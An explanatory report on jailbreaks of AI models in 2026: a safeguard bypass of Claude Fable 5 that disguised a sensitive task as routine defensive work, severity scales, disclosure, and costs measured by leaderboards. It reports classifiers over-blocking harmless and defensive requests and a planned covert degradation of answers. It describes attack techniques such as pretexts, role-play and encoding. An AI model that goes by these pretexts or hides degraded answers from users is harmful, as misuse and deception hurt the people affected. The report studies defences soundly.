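In June 2026 Anthropic had to update a misuse classifier while the model it protected, Claude Fable 5, was offline. The company had released Fable 5 on 9 June along with Claude Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. On 12 June the US government applied export controls to both after learning of a report describing how Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards by presenting a sensitive task as routine defensive work. According to Anthropic, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

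Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals, so it suspended both models for everyone. It then reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, and trained a new classifier to block the reported behaviour. Tom's Hardware reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Department of Commerce's AI testing body, reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a "fragile truce" between the company and the administration.

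Anthropic tested the safeguards before launch, but its published results mostly concerned other kinds of failure. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that an outside bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. Fable 5 also complied with none of an outside partner's harmful requests about planning attacks, developing exploits and evading defences, even when the partner added any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short test but didn't complete one. These results are compatible with Amazon's, because a technique that fails to unlock a whole class of harmful requests can still get one sensitive task past the filter by making it look ordinary.

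### Four categories and a wide margin

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a detailed list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should block.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, removing stolen data, building or debugging malware | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
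| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find, testing encryption protocols | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, responding to incidents, taking malware apart | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

The prohibited group contains tasks that help attackers far more than defenders. Anthropic leaves fraud without malware, cheating in games and automated CAPTCHA solving outside these classifiers' scope, although other classifiers block some of these.

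Vulnerability finding appears in two of the groups. Anthropic wants to allow most of it because defenders have to find flaws before they can fix them. Anthropic also argues that defenders gain more from published flaws than attackers do. It aims to block only searches where Fable 5 would find flaws that other widely available models would miss.

This rule is hard for a classifier to apply, because the right answer depends on what other companies' models can do. The user's message doesn't contain that information, and it changes whenever a company releases a better model. An input classifier also has to estimate how difficult a flaw will be to find before anyone has found it.

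The enlarged safety margin covers some of this uncertainty by including much of the low-risk group and some benign requests. A user who gets past the classifier may therefore have reached only something Anthropic would have preferred to allow, which Anthropic calls a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak is more serious and unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, while a universal jailbreak is the most serious kind. Anthropic classes every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June, including Amazon's, as minor.

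That description fits the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report better than it fits the exploit code. If other models could find the same flaws, finding them belongs to the low-risk group. But Anthropic's list puts exploit development in the high-risk group, with no exception for easy exploits, and the company says it blocks automatic generation of them.

### What the new classifier achieved

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, it says, the model may give some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

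Both claims come from Anthropic, and the percentage covers only the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts it tested or how well the classifier handles variations on the same disguise. Such variations can matter, because the updates Peng and colleagues tested worked less well on unfamiliar versions of the same strategies.

CAISI's opinion is also available only through Anthropic, which says the centre's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". Infosecurity Magazine repeats this and attributes it to Anthropic. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says CAISI independently verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't include that claim. The reported praise also covers the old safeguards, which Amazon had already bypassed, so it provides little evidence of how much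 the update helped.

The updated classifier flags harmless requests more often than before during routine coding and debugging, as Anthropic acknowledged when it announced the change. The announcement did not include a rate for these false positives. Some increase was likely, because the bypass had made a sensitive task look like routine coding or debugging.

### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic mainly argues that Amazon's technique gave attackers nothing new. It says that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and its own Claude Opus 4.8, also found the flaws that Amazon reported. Anthropic also tested eight other models on the single exploit demonstration, and all eight, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same result. It concludes that the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos-class models apart.

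The US government was worried about what else users might get from Fable 5 by bypassing its filter, according to Resilient Cyber. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, and Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. If users could get past the filter, they might get those abilities from a model on general sale.

Techzine sided with Anthropic and called the bypass minor at most, but admitted that it knew very little about the specifics. Its argument relies mainly on the same comparison with weaker models, so it isn't independent evidence.

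Anthropic's comparison shows that the reported outputs were probably not very dangerous, but it doesn't establish how dangerous the technique was. Suppose a disguise makes the classifier treat any search for vulnerabilities as routine. Fable 5 would find the same flaws as Opus 4.8 on an easy target, but on a hard one it might find a flaw that Opus 4.8 would miss. The disguise would then have let through what the filter is meant to block. To rule this out, testers would have to try the technique on harder targets, and Anthropic describes no such test.

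Anthropic also had a strong commercial reason to consider the bypass minor, since two of its products were off the market. But it named the models it had tested, so Amazon and the government, which both took part in the review, could repeat the comparison. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic had changed the classifier, so its decision doesn't show whether officials came to accept the company's view of the original bypass.

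### What honest users lost

When one of Fable 5's classifiers flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model at launch, normally answers instead, and the user is told about the switch. At launch, the classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competing one. This fallback is much better for users than a refusal, as Anthropic argues, but someone who chose Fable 5 because a problem was too hard for Opus 4.8 still doesn't get the help they wanted.

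The filter initially blocked some harmless questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after launch triggered a switch to Opus 4.8, though the same question got a normal answer by the time the article appeared. Anthropic had deliberately made the biology filter very broad because it worried that well-funded groups might use the model for dangerous research. It sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 so that it could release Fable 5 sooner.

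Anthropic also planned to reduce the quality of Fable 5's answers, without telling users, when a request seemed aimed at developing frontier language models. Understanding AI reports that Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, called this "appalling" and that Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the White House, also objected. The day after the launch, Anthropic said it would openly switch these users to Opus 4.8 instead.

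The change matters to honest users because they can work around a block only if they know about it. With hidden degradation, a researcher measuring Fable 5's abilities could have published a misleadingly low score without realising that the filter had interfered. A visible fallback also helps attackers, because they can see that their disguise has failed and try another.

Security researchers complained that the classifiers stopped legitimate defensive work. Resilient Cyber's author, who was preparing an article about jailbreaks, asked Fable 5 for recent literature on them, and the classifier switched the conversation to Opus 4.8. Anthropic lists news, policy and high-level descriptions of cyber activity as benign, so the switch was probably a mistake by the company's own standards.

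The July blocks on Hugging Face's reverse engineering were more serious because the company was under attack at the time. Anthropic lists both incident response and reverse engineering malware as benign, so Fable 5's classifiers weren't meant to block this work.

*Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that a later model, Claude Opus 5, also hands flagged cybersecurity exchanges to Opus 4.8, but less often than Fable 5 does. Anthropic deliberately kept cybersecurity tasks out of Opus 5's training, and it can block less on a model that is less dangerous without a filter. The drop in handoffs therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's classifiers have become more accurate.

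### What the published rates measure

Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5 trigger a fallback in less than 5% of sessions on average. This rate isn't directly comparable to the 0.05% that Anthropic reported for its second-generation Constitutional Classifiers, because the two figures measure different things.

| Published figure | What it counts | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 5% | Sessions with at least one fallback | All of Fable 5's classifier subjects, in early data from before the June update |
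| 0.05% | Share of traffic flagged | The second-generation Constitutional Classifiers, on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025 |
| 0.38 percentage points | Increase in refusals across 5,000 conversations | An earlier version of those classifiers, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Over 99% | Attempts blocked | Only the technique in Amazon's report, after the June update |

A session can contain many requests, and one fallback is enough for the whole session to count. In an invented example, each request has a 0.1% chance of triggering a fallback, and a session contains 50 requests. If the chances are independent, the share of sessions with at least one fallback is:

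1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

A filter that interrupts one request in 1,000 could therefore interrupt nearly one session in 20. Anthropic hasn't said how long a typical Fable 5 session is, so nobody can use this formula to calculate the real rate per request.

The 5% figure includes requests that the classifiers were right to flag, so it is not a false positive rate either. It is an average over all users. A novelist might never see a fallback, while a biologist might see one in nearly every session, because most biology requests triggered one at launch. The figure also predates the June update, so it doesn't include the extra blocks on coding and debugging.

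### Anthropic's severity scale

The argument over Amazon's report was hard to settle partly because AI companies and governments had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity. In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a scale it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

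A reviewer scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a human expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- Breadth is how many different targets or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
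- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack, once they have it.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. One that is already public gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher has kept confidential, gets 0.

If the capability gain is 0, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, the reviewer adds the scores to get a provisional level, which the reviewer may raise but not lower. The reviewer might raise it if a narrow technique revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, if nobody can fix the weakness soon, or if an attacker could combine it with another unfixed weakness.

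Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes two of Anthropic's example ratings. A publicly shared prompt that disables the model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks would be rated CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection, a common attack on databases, would be rated CJS-0 if it came from ordinary tutorials.

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to explain how the score for the same model behavior depends on the date. Log4Shell, a critical flaw in the widely used logging software Log4j, became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model and gotten it to find the flaw then, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain would be 0 and the jailbreak would score only CJS-0.

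This moving baseline makes sense as a measure of added danger, because an attacker gains little from a jailbreak that only replaces a free scanner. But it also means that a jailbreak of one company's model counts as less severe once another company releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. If every company measured its own failures this way, the least protected of the widely available models would set the standard for the rest.

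The scale would also have favoured Anthropic in June. If weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the capability gain was 0, which made the bypass CJS-0. An official worried about harder targets could accept every rule in the draft and still disagree with that score, because the dispute was about what the technique could do.

For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. The announcement sets no deadlines for less severe cases.

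### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

Techzine objected to Anthropic writing rules that its competitors might have to follow, and pointed out that OpenAI was not among the named partners. A second scale, the Frontier Model Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework, partly addresses this objection. The forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Kumari in *Explained*. It released version 1.0 of the framework in November 2026 and is accepting comments until 21 December.

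The framework closely resembles Anthropic's draft. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, it has four scores from 0 to 3, grouped into severity (how serious the jailbreak is) and likelihood (how easy it is to find and use). The framework's baseline moves as other models and tools improve.

| | Anthropic's draft | Frontier Model Forum, version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain, with a top score of 4 for expert-level help | Capability gain, with a top score of 3 when the model performs much as it would without safeguards |
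| How widely it works | Breadth, with 0 for a single vulnerability | Capability scope, with 3 for at least two unrelated kinds of cyber work |
| Effort needed to use it | Ease of weaponisation | Ease of deployment, with 3 if a novice can automate an attack |
| Effort needed to obtain it | Discoverability | Ease of discovery, with 3 if anyone can look it up |
| Final rating | Sum of the scores, converted to CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Severity and likelihood added, then rated from low to critical |
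| Limits on the rating | Reviewers can raise it but not lower it | Capability gain acts as both a floor and a ceiling |

The two scales use different standards for the highest capability gain. Anthropic compares the output with what an expert could do, whereas the forum compares the jailbroken model with the same model without safeguards. A complete bypass of a weak model might nearly fit the forum's description of a 3 without producing anything that would impress an expert. The moving baseline should prevent most such cases, because a jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools scores 0 on any model.

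The forum's special treatment of capability gain addresses a weakness of simple addition. Suppose two hypothetical jailbreaks each receive four scores from 0 to 3. One gives attackers a small advantage but is broad, public and easy to use, so it scores 1 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 10. The other gives nearly the full power of an unprotected model but is narrow, secret and difficult to use, so it scores 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 6. Addition alone would give the minor jailbreak much higher priority for repair. Anthropic's draft covers the case where capability gain is 0 but otherwise relies on reviewers to raise a score that seems too low.

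A score of 0 under the forum's framework means that a company should still address the problem, but through ordinary policies and security ratings. The forum advises against relying on the framework while it is still collecting comments.

Both scales take their general approach from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws in ordinary software from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber says the history of CVSS is a warning, because many organisations used its scores to decide what to fix first, even though the scores don't show whether attackers are using a flaw or can reach the affected computer. The article cites research that found this no better than choosing flaws at random, and says the US cybersecurity agency has replaced its CVSS-based repair rules with a broader method.

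A jailbreak score could mislead people in the same way, because a technique that causes minor trouble in a customer-service chatbot could be disastrous in an agent that controls a company's live systems. Resilient Cyber therefore wants scores to reflect what the model can reach and do in each deployment. It also wants an independent standards body to maintain the scale, because a company that scores its own jailbreaks has a conflict of interest.

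### Reporting a jailbreak

A severity scale is useful only if companies hear about jailbreaks, and many give researchers no proper way to report them. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with any concrete way to do so. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that its model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

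The routes that do exist for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks are heavily restricted. OpenAI and Anthropic each require researchers to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. Researchers may also be unable to warn a second company whose model has the same weakness, because the agreements don't clearly allow it.

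Each company then grades the reports itself, using criteria it doesn't publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that companies have a reason to understate the severity, since they like to advertise how well their models withstand testing. Companies may also be reluctant to acknowledge a report at all, because a written record of a known danger could help someone sue them.

Anthropic's new reporting programme for Fable 5 is much more open. Anyone can submit a cyber jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies. But the programme doesn't pay researchers, and it covers only cyber jailbreaks of that model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic made this channel more open than its biological and chemical one because of the pressure it came under in June, rather than because cyber risks are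 more severe.

If a researcher publishes a working jailbreak before the company has fixed it, criminals can use it too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this reason for secrecy but propose a time limit on it. Once the company had released a fix or the time limit had passed, researchers could describe their work in general terms, but they could not publish the full prompts or the harmful answers.

Google also says it excludes jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Evidence from retraining classifiers supports their claim for known techniques but is weaker for new ones.

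In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them by a shared standard, and notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time. They would model it on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988. Both find or test for jailbreaks and would benefit from such a system, but they also have direct experience of how reporting works now. A clearinghouse would need very good security, because its collection of unfixed jailbreaks would be valuable to thieves.

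Such a body could have given Amazon, Anthropic and the government an independent assessment of the same evidence in June. It could also have tried the technique on harder targets before officials had to decide what to do. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities took a first step towards one by releasing FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the CERT Coordination Center's existing process. AI companies can still choose whether to respond to these reports.

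## Are the filters gaining on the attackers?

Every filter lets some attacks through, so a perfect block rate is a poor test of progress. The filters are gaining if each successful misuse takes more money, time or skill than it used to. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI describing a similar goal, which is to make "malicious use at scale harder" while still supporting everyday security work.

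The usual score, the share of attacks that succeed within a fixed number of attempts, doesn't measure an attacker's effort. *Risk Under Pressure*, a paper on testing language models, notes that some attacks can take orders of magnitude more computation than others. Two attacks might each succeed half the time within 100 attempts, even though one costs $5 to run and the other $5,000. The paper proposes counting the total computation an attacker uses.

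People also have to agree on what counts as a successful jailbreak. In June 2026 a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5. Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek that Anthropic disputed this, saying that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. If Anthropic was right, the episode doesn't show how hard it is for an attacker to get a useful answer.

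### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

Many tests run a fixed list of known attacks against a filter, and the provider may have trained the filter on those attacks or similar ones. Real attackers change their attacks in response to the filter. If a filter blocks 99 of 100 known attacks, its failure rate looks like 1%, but an attacker who works through the list will find the one that succeeds and can then use it every time. If all 100 fail, the attacker can alter the most promising one and try again.

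*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attacks adapted to them. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the attack success rates reported from the original tests were mostly near zero.

A fixed test is still a good way to expose weak filters, because a filter that fails against known attacks will also fail against people who can improve on those attacks. Passing the test is much weaker evidence that a filter is strong.

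### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, published the broadest public comparison of attack costs in July 2026. For its *AI Security Leaderboard*, it collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. The techniques include role-play, false claims of authority and ways of encoding text. FAR.AI's software combined them at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red teamer put together another 500.

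The researchers ran all 1,500 attacks against each model in three rounds, to avoid paying for full tests of attacks that were obviously failing. An attack first had to work on at least half of eight harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. It then had to work on half of another 24. FAR.AI tested the remaining attacks on the full set of 72 requests and counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 54 of them.

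| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Above an estimated $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Above an estimated $14,000 |

The first two costs are averages. FAR.AI divided what it spent on each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, so the $58 for Grok 4.5 implies total spending of roughly $3,700.

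For the other two models, this would mean dividing by zero, so FAR.AI calculated a lower bound instead. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of 1,000 failures in a row (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). An attacker would then need about 333 attempts, on average, to find an attack that worked. FAR.AI used this kind of reasoning to estimate with 95% confidence that finding a universal jailbreak would cost at least $14,200, if one exists.

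That floor depends on the size of the test. If FAR.AI had run 2,000 attacks and all had failed, the same calculation would have given a floor about twice as high, with no change in the filter. Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 have the same $14,200 floor in biology because FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either, so the figures can't show which has the better biology filter.

For the weaker models, the estimated cost of a jailbreak also depends on the method used. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, puts the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain at $24. A second method in the technical report accounts for near-duplicate jailbreaks and the cost of confirming that a jailbreak works reliably, and gives $206. If the attacker skips the cheap first round of testing, the estimate is $954. The models stay in the same order under each method, so the ranking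 is more reliable than any of the prices.

These prices cover only what the provider charges for running the model. They assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, and leave out the attacker's time and the risk that the provider will ban the account partway through.

Skill made a large difference on the weaker models. About 6% of random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks in at least one domain, compared with 77% of the expert's attacks. The expert's experience didn't help against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but the expert had to choose the attacks before seeing how any model responded.

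FAR.AI deliberately left out attacks that adapt to their target, which it says can be particularly effective against the best-protected models. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's head, says this wasn't the hardest possible test, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*. The researchers also didn't check whether the answers were accurate enough to help an attacker.

In a check of 600 answers, the automatic graders missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks that people had identified, so the counts for Grok and Gemini may be too low. These misses probably don't explain the zeros, since human reviewers found no successful jailbreaks among 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

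FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, so the test can't show whether Anthropic's or OpenAI's safeguards improved from one model to the next. The results did change for SpaceXAI's models, with the expert finding ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In every other domain, the expert found a similar or higher number in Grok 4.5.

### Hours of expert work

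The UK government's AI Security Institute lets its testers adapt their attacks. It measures how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, which makes its figures better evidence of the difficulty a skilled attacker faces.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares biological misuse tests of two leading systems released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. An expert broke the first system in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second took more than seven hours and a new jailbreak, about 40 times as much work.

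The institute doesn't name the systems, so the difference may partly reflect two companies' priorities rather than progress over time. The difference also applies to one of the most heavily defended subjects. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, says jailbreaking took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. He adds that open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

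At that time, the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. The jailbroken systems answered nearly as accurately as a similar model without safeguards. The filters had gained a great deal in biology by the definition at the start of this section, even though they had never stopped the institute's experts.

More capable models were not generally harder to break. When the institute compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks in a public competition, capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance. It concludes that a safeguard's strength depends mostly on how much effort the company puts into it. A better model can be easier to attack, because it may be able to process a language or code that the weaker classifier monitoring it cannot.

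The institute tested GPT-5.6 too, which makes it a useful check on FAR.AI's results. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's system card says the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks worked on long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and didn't seem to make the model less capable. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks before release, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

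FAR.AI tested the released version, with those attacks blocked, so the two results don't strictly conflict. But they show that a clean result on a fixed test can mean little against an expert who adapts. At a hypothetical rate of $200 an hour, five hours of an expert's work would cost $1,000, far below FAR.AI's floor of $14,200. That floor applies only to a random search through its own collection of attacks.

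The institute's figures also don't form a continuous trend, because the rise from ten minutes to seven hours concerns biology and the GPT-5.6 result concerns cyberattacks. They support a large gain for biology and a smaller or less certain one against cyberattacks.

### Why simple lies still worked

In Cisco Talos's logs, published a few weeks after the leaderboard, attackers get help from AI systems simply by claiming to have permission. This does not rule out that the strongest filters have become much harder to break, because those filters cover few subjects and models.

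Companies have put most of their effort into biological weapons and, more recently, cyberattacks, while most of the documented lies served ordinary fraud or intrusion. Anthropic's cyber classifiers on Fable 5, for example, don't cover fraud that involves no malware. The UK institute notes that subjects with few legitimate uses may be easier to defend, since blocking them inconveniences fewer people. The institute also found that models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak, even on subjects that a company tries to guard.

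FAR.AI also made half of its requests technical questions that would be harmful whoever asked them, so that a pretext would make little difference. It avoided requests that become innocent when the user leaves out their purpose. The other half made the harmful intent plain. This was a sensible way to get clear results, but it excluded much of the dual-use work in which a false claim of authorisation is most effective, so a model could withstand all 1,500 attacks and still help an impostor scan a stranger's server.

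Many of the known attackers also used less protected models. Only one case in Anthropic's September report involved Fable or Mythos, and several of the others began before Fable 5 came out in June. Talos often doesn't identify the model, so nobody can calculate what share of the misuse in its logs got past a strong filter.

### Moves and countermoves

Attackers and providers repeatedly respond to each other, but they have different information. An attacker learns almost immediately whether an attempt worked. The provider sees far more traffic but may miss the successful attempts, because a well-disguised request looks like an ordinary one.

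A provider can learn from outside researchers about jailbreaks it missed. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that a researcher with no good way to report a jailbreak may be tempted to sell it on the black market, a risk Anthropic has acknowledged. Attackers can also read about new techniques on public forums. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have an agreement to share information about jailbreaks, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the companies to publish how much they use it.

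Providers can also look for weaknesses before attackers do. OpenAI spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100 graphics chip searching automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost more than $1.4 million. Few attackers could afford this, but an attacker needs only one weakness that the search missed. OpenAI continues the search after release. When someone reports a jailbreak, it reproduces the attack, blocks it and tests again.

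A patch takes the provider staff time and computing power, and it may block more honest users, as the June update to Fable 5 did. How much it hinders attackers depends on how much it covers. FAR.AI's 67 building blocks can form more than 100 million different attacks, so blocking one exact combination leaves nearly all the others usable. FAR.AI adapted published jailbreaks instead of copying them because it expected providers to have blocked the exact wording of well-known prompts, but not necessarily the technique behind them.

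A simple formula shows why both speed and breadth matter:

attacker's effort per day of access = hours needed to find a jailbreak ÷ days until the provider blocks it

In the invented examples below, a new jailbreak takes seven hours to find, but a variation on an old one takes half an hour.

| Provider's response | Work for the next jailbreak | Time it keeps working | Effort per day of access |
|---|---|---|---|
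| Slow patch that blocks the whole technique | 7 hours | 28 days | 15 minutes |
| Fast patch that blocks one version | 30 minutes | 2 days | 15 minutes |
| Fast patch that blocks the whole technique | 7 hours | 2 days | 3.5 hours |

The provider in the second row responds 14 times as fast as the one in the first, but the attacker is no worse off. Only the response in the third row makes access much harder to get. Peng and colleagues found that retraining on generated variants can produce a patch like the one in the third row for a known technique. This is harder when honest users truthfully give the same reason as the attacker's pretext.

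The formula also leaves out attackers sharing a jailbreak. If 100 people use the same discovery, the work per person falls to a hundredth. But the provider has many more chances to notice a widely shared jailbreak, so it may stop working sooner.

### Switching to another model

An attacker doesn't have to keep fighting the same filter. The cost of a misuse is therefore closer to:

cost of misuse = lowest cost of breaking any available model that can do the task

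Finding a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs $58 by FAR.AI's simple average. If all four models on FAR.AI's leaderboard can help with a particular attack, the attacker can use Grok 4.5, and would still pay $58 if Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 a hundred times harder to break. The improvement would matter only for a task that the models that are cheaper to jailbreak couldn't do.

Some attackers in the published cases switched models, including the Spanish-speaking operator in the Talos logs and the operator of the biology platform. Open-weight models make this easy, because an attacker can cheaply remove the refusal training and run the model without a separate classifier. The developer can't patch a copy on someone else's computer.

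Sceptics can use these facts to argue that filters only displace misuse. On this view, a provider that strengthens its filter improves its own record, while the attacker does the same harm with another company's model. Honest users bear most of the burden, because they are more likely to stay with the product and obey its rules. The provider also can no longer monitor the attacker, who may next use a model on a private computer where nobody is watching.

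The argument is strong for tasks that many models can already do. Weaker models can write phishing emails too, so a better filter on Fable 5 will do little to reduce phishing. Filters can still catch attackers who don't know how to switch models or don't bother to, but the published cases don't show how many people give up after a refusal.

Switching models also has drawbacks for attackers, however. According to FAR.AI, an attacker who tries several models may find a weak one, but may first settle for something less harmful or attract a security team's attention. The replacement may also be less capable, and the UK institute's answer to the sceptics depends on this. It accepts that safeguards won't prevent all misuse, but argues that strong ones on the most capable models can delay when attackers get a dangerous ability cheaply, giving defenders time to fix vulnerable software and governments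 time to prepare.

Anthropic says the model underlying Claude Fable 5 is far better than Claude Opus 4.8 at tasks such as exploit development. But because of the filter's fallback to Opus 4.8, Fable 5 performs only about as well as the older model in cybersecurity tests. An attacker who can't get past the filter therefore gets only the older model's level of help. The filter protects people only until the attacker can get help similar to the stronger model's from another source.

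The UK AI Security Institute found in 2026 that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If this continues, a perfect filter on a new closed model would delay wide access to its cyber abilities by about half a year or less. Each new model would start another delay, but defenders would have less time to use it.

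The delay could be even shorter if an equally capable closed model has weak safeguards. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were both flagship models when FAR.AI broke them so cheaply. Unlike the developers of open-weight models, SpaceXAI and Google can add filters after release, and FAR.AI says other companies already run defences against every kind of attack that succeeded. The closed models with the weakest safeguards are therefore the obvious place to spend more effort. Another layer of filtering on Claude Fable 5 would add little protection against an attacker who could do the same job with Grok 4.5.

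Developers of open-weight models have fewer options. One is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. In October 2026 the UK institute reported that this worked well for open-weight protein models and left their other abilities largely intact, but that further training might restore the abilities that filtering had removed.

How much a delay helps also depends on who can use it. If a closed model finds a flaw in hospital software and an open-weight model can find the same flaw five months later, the hospital has five months to install a fix. A filter that stops the hospital's security team from using the closed model wastes part of that time.
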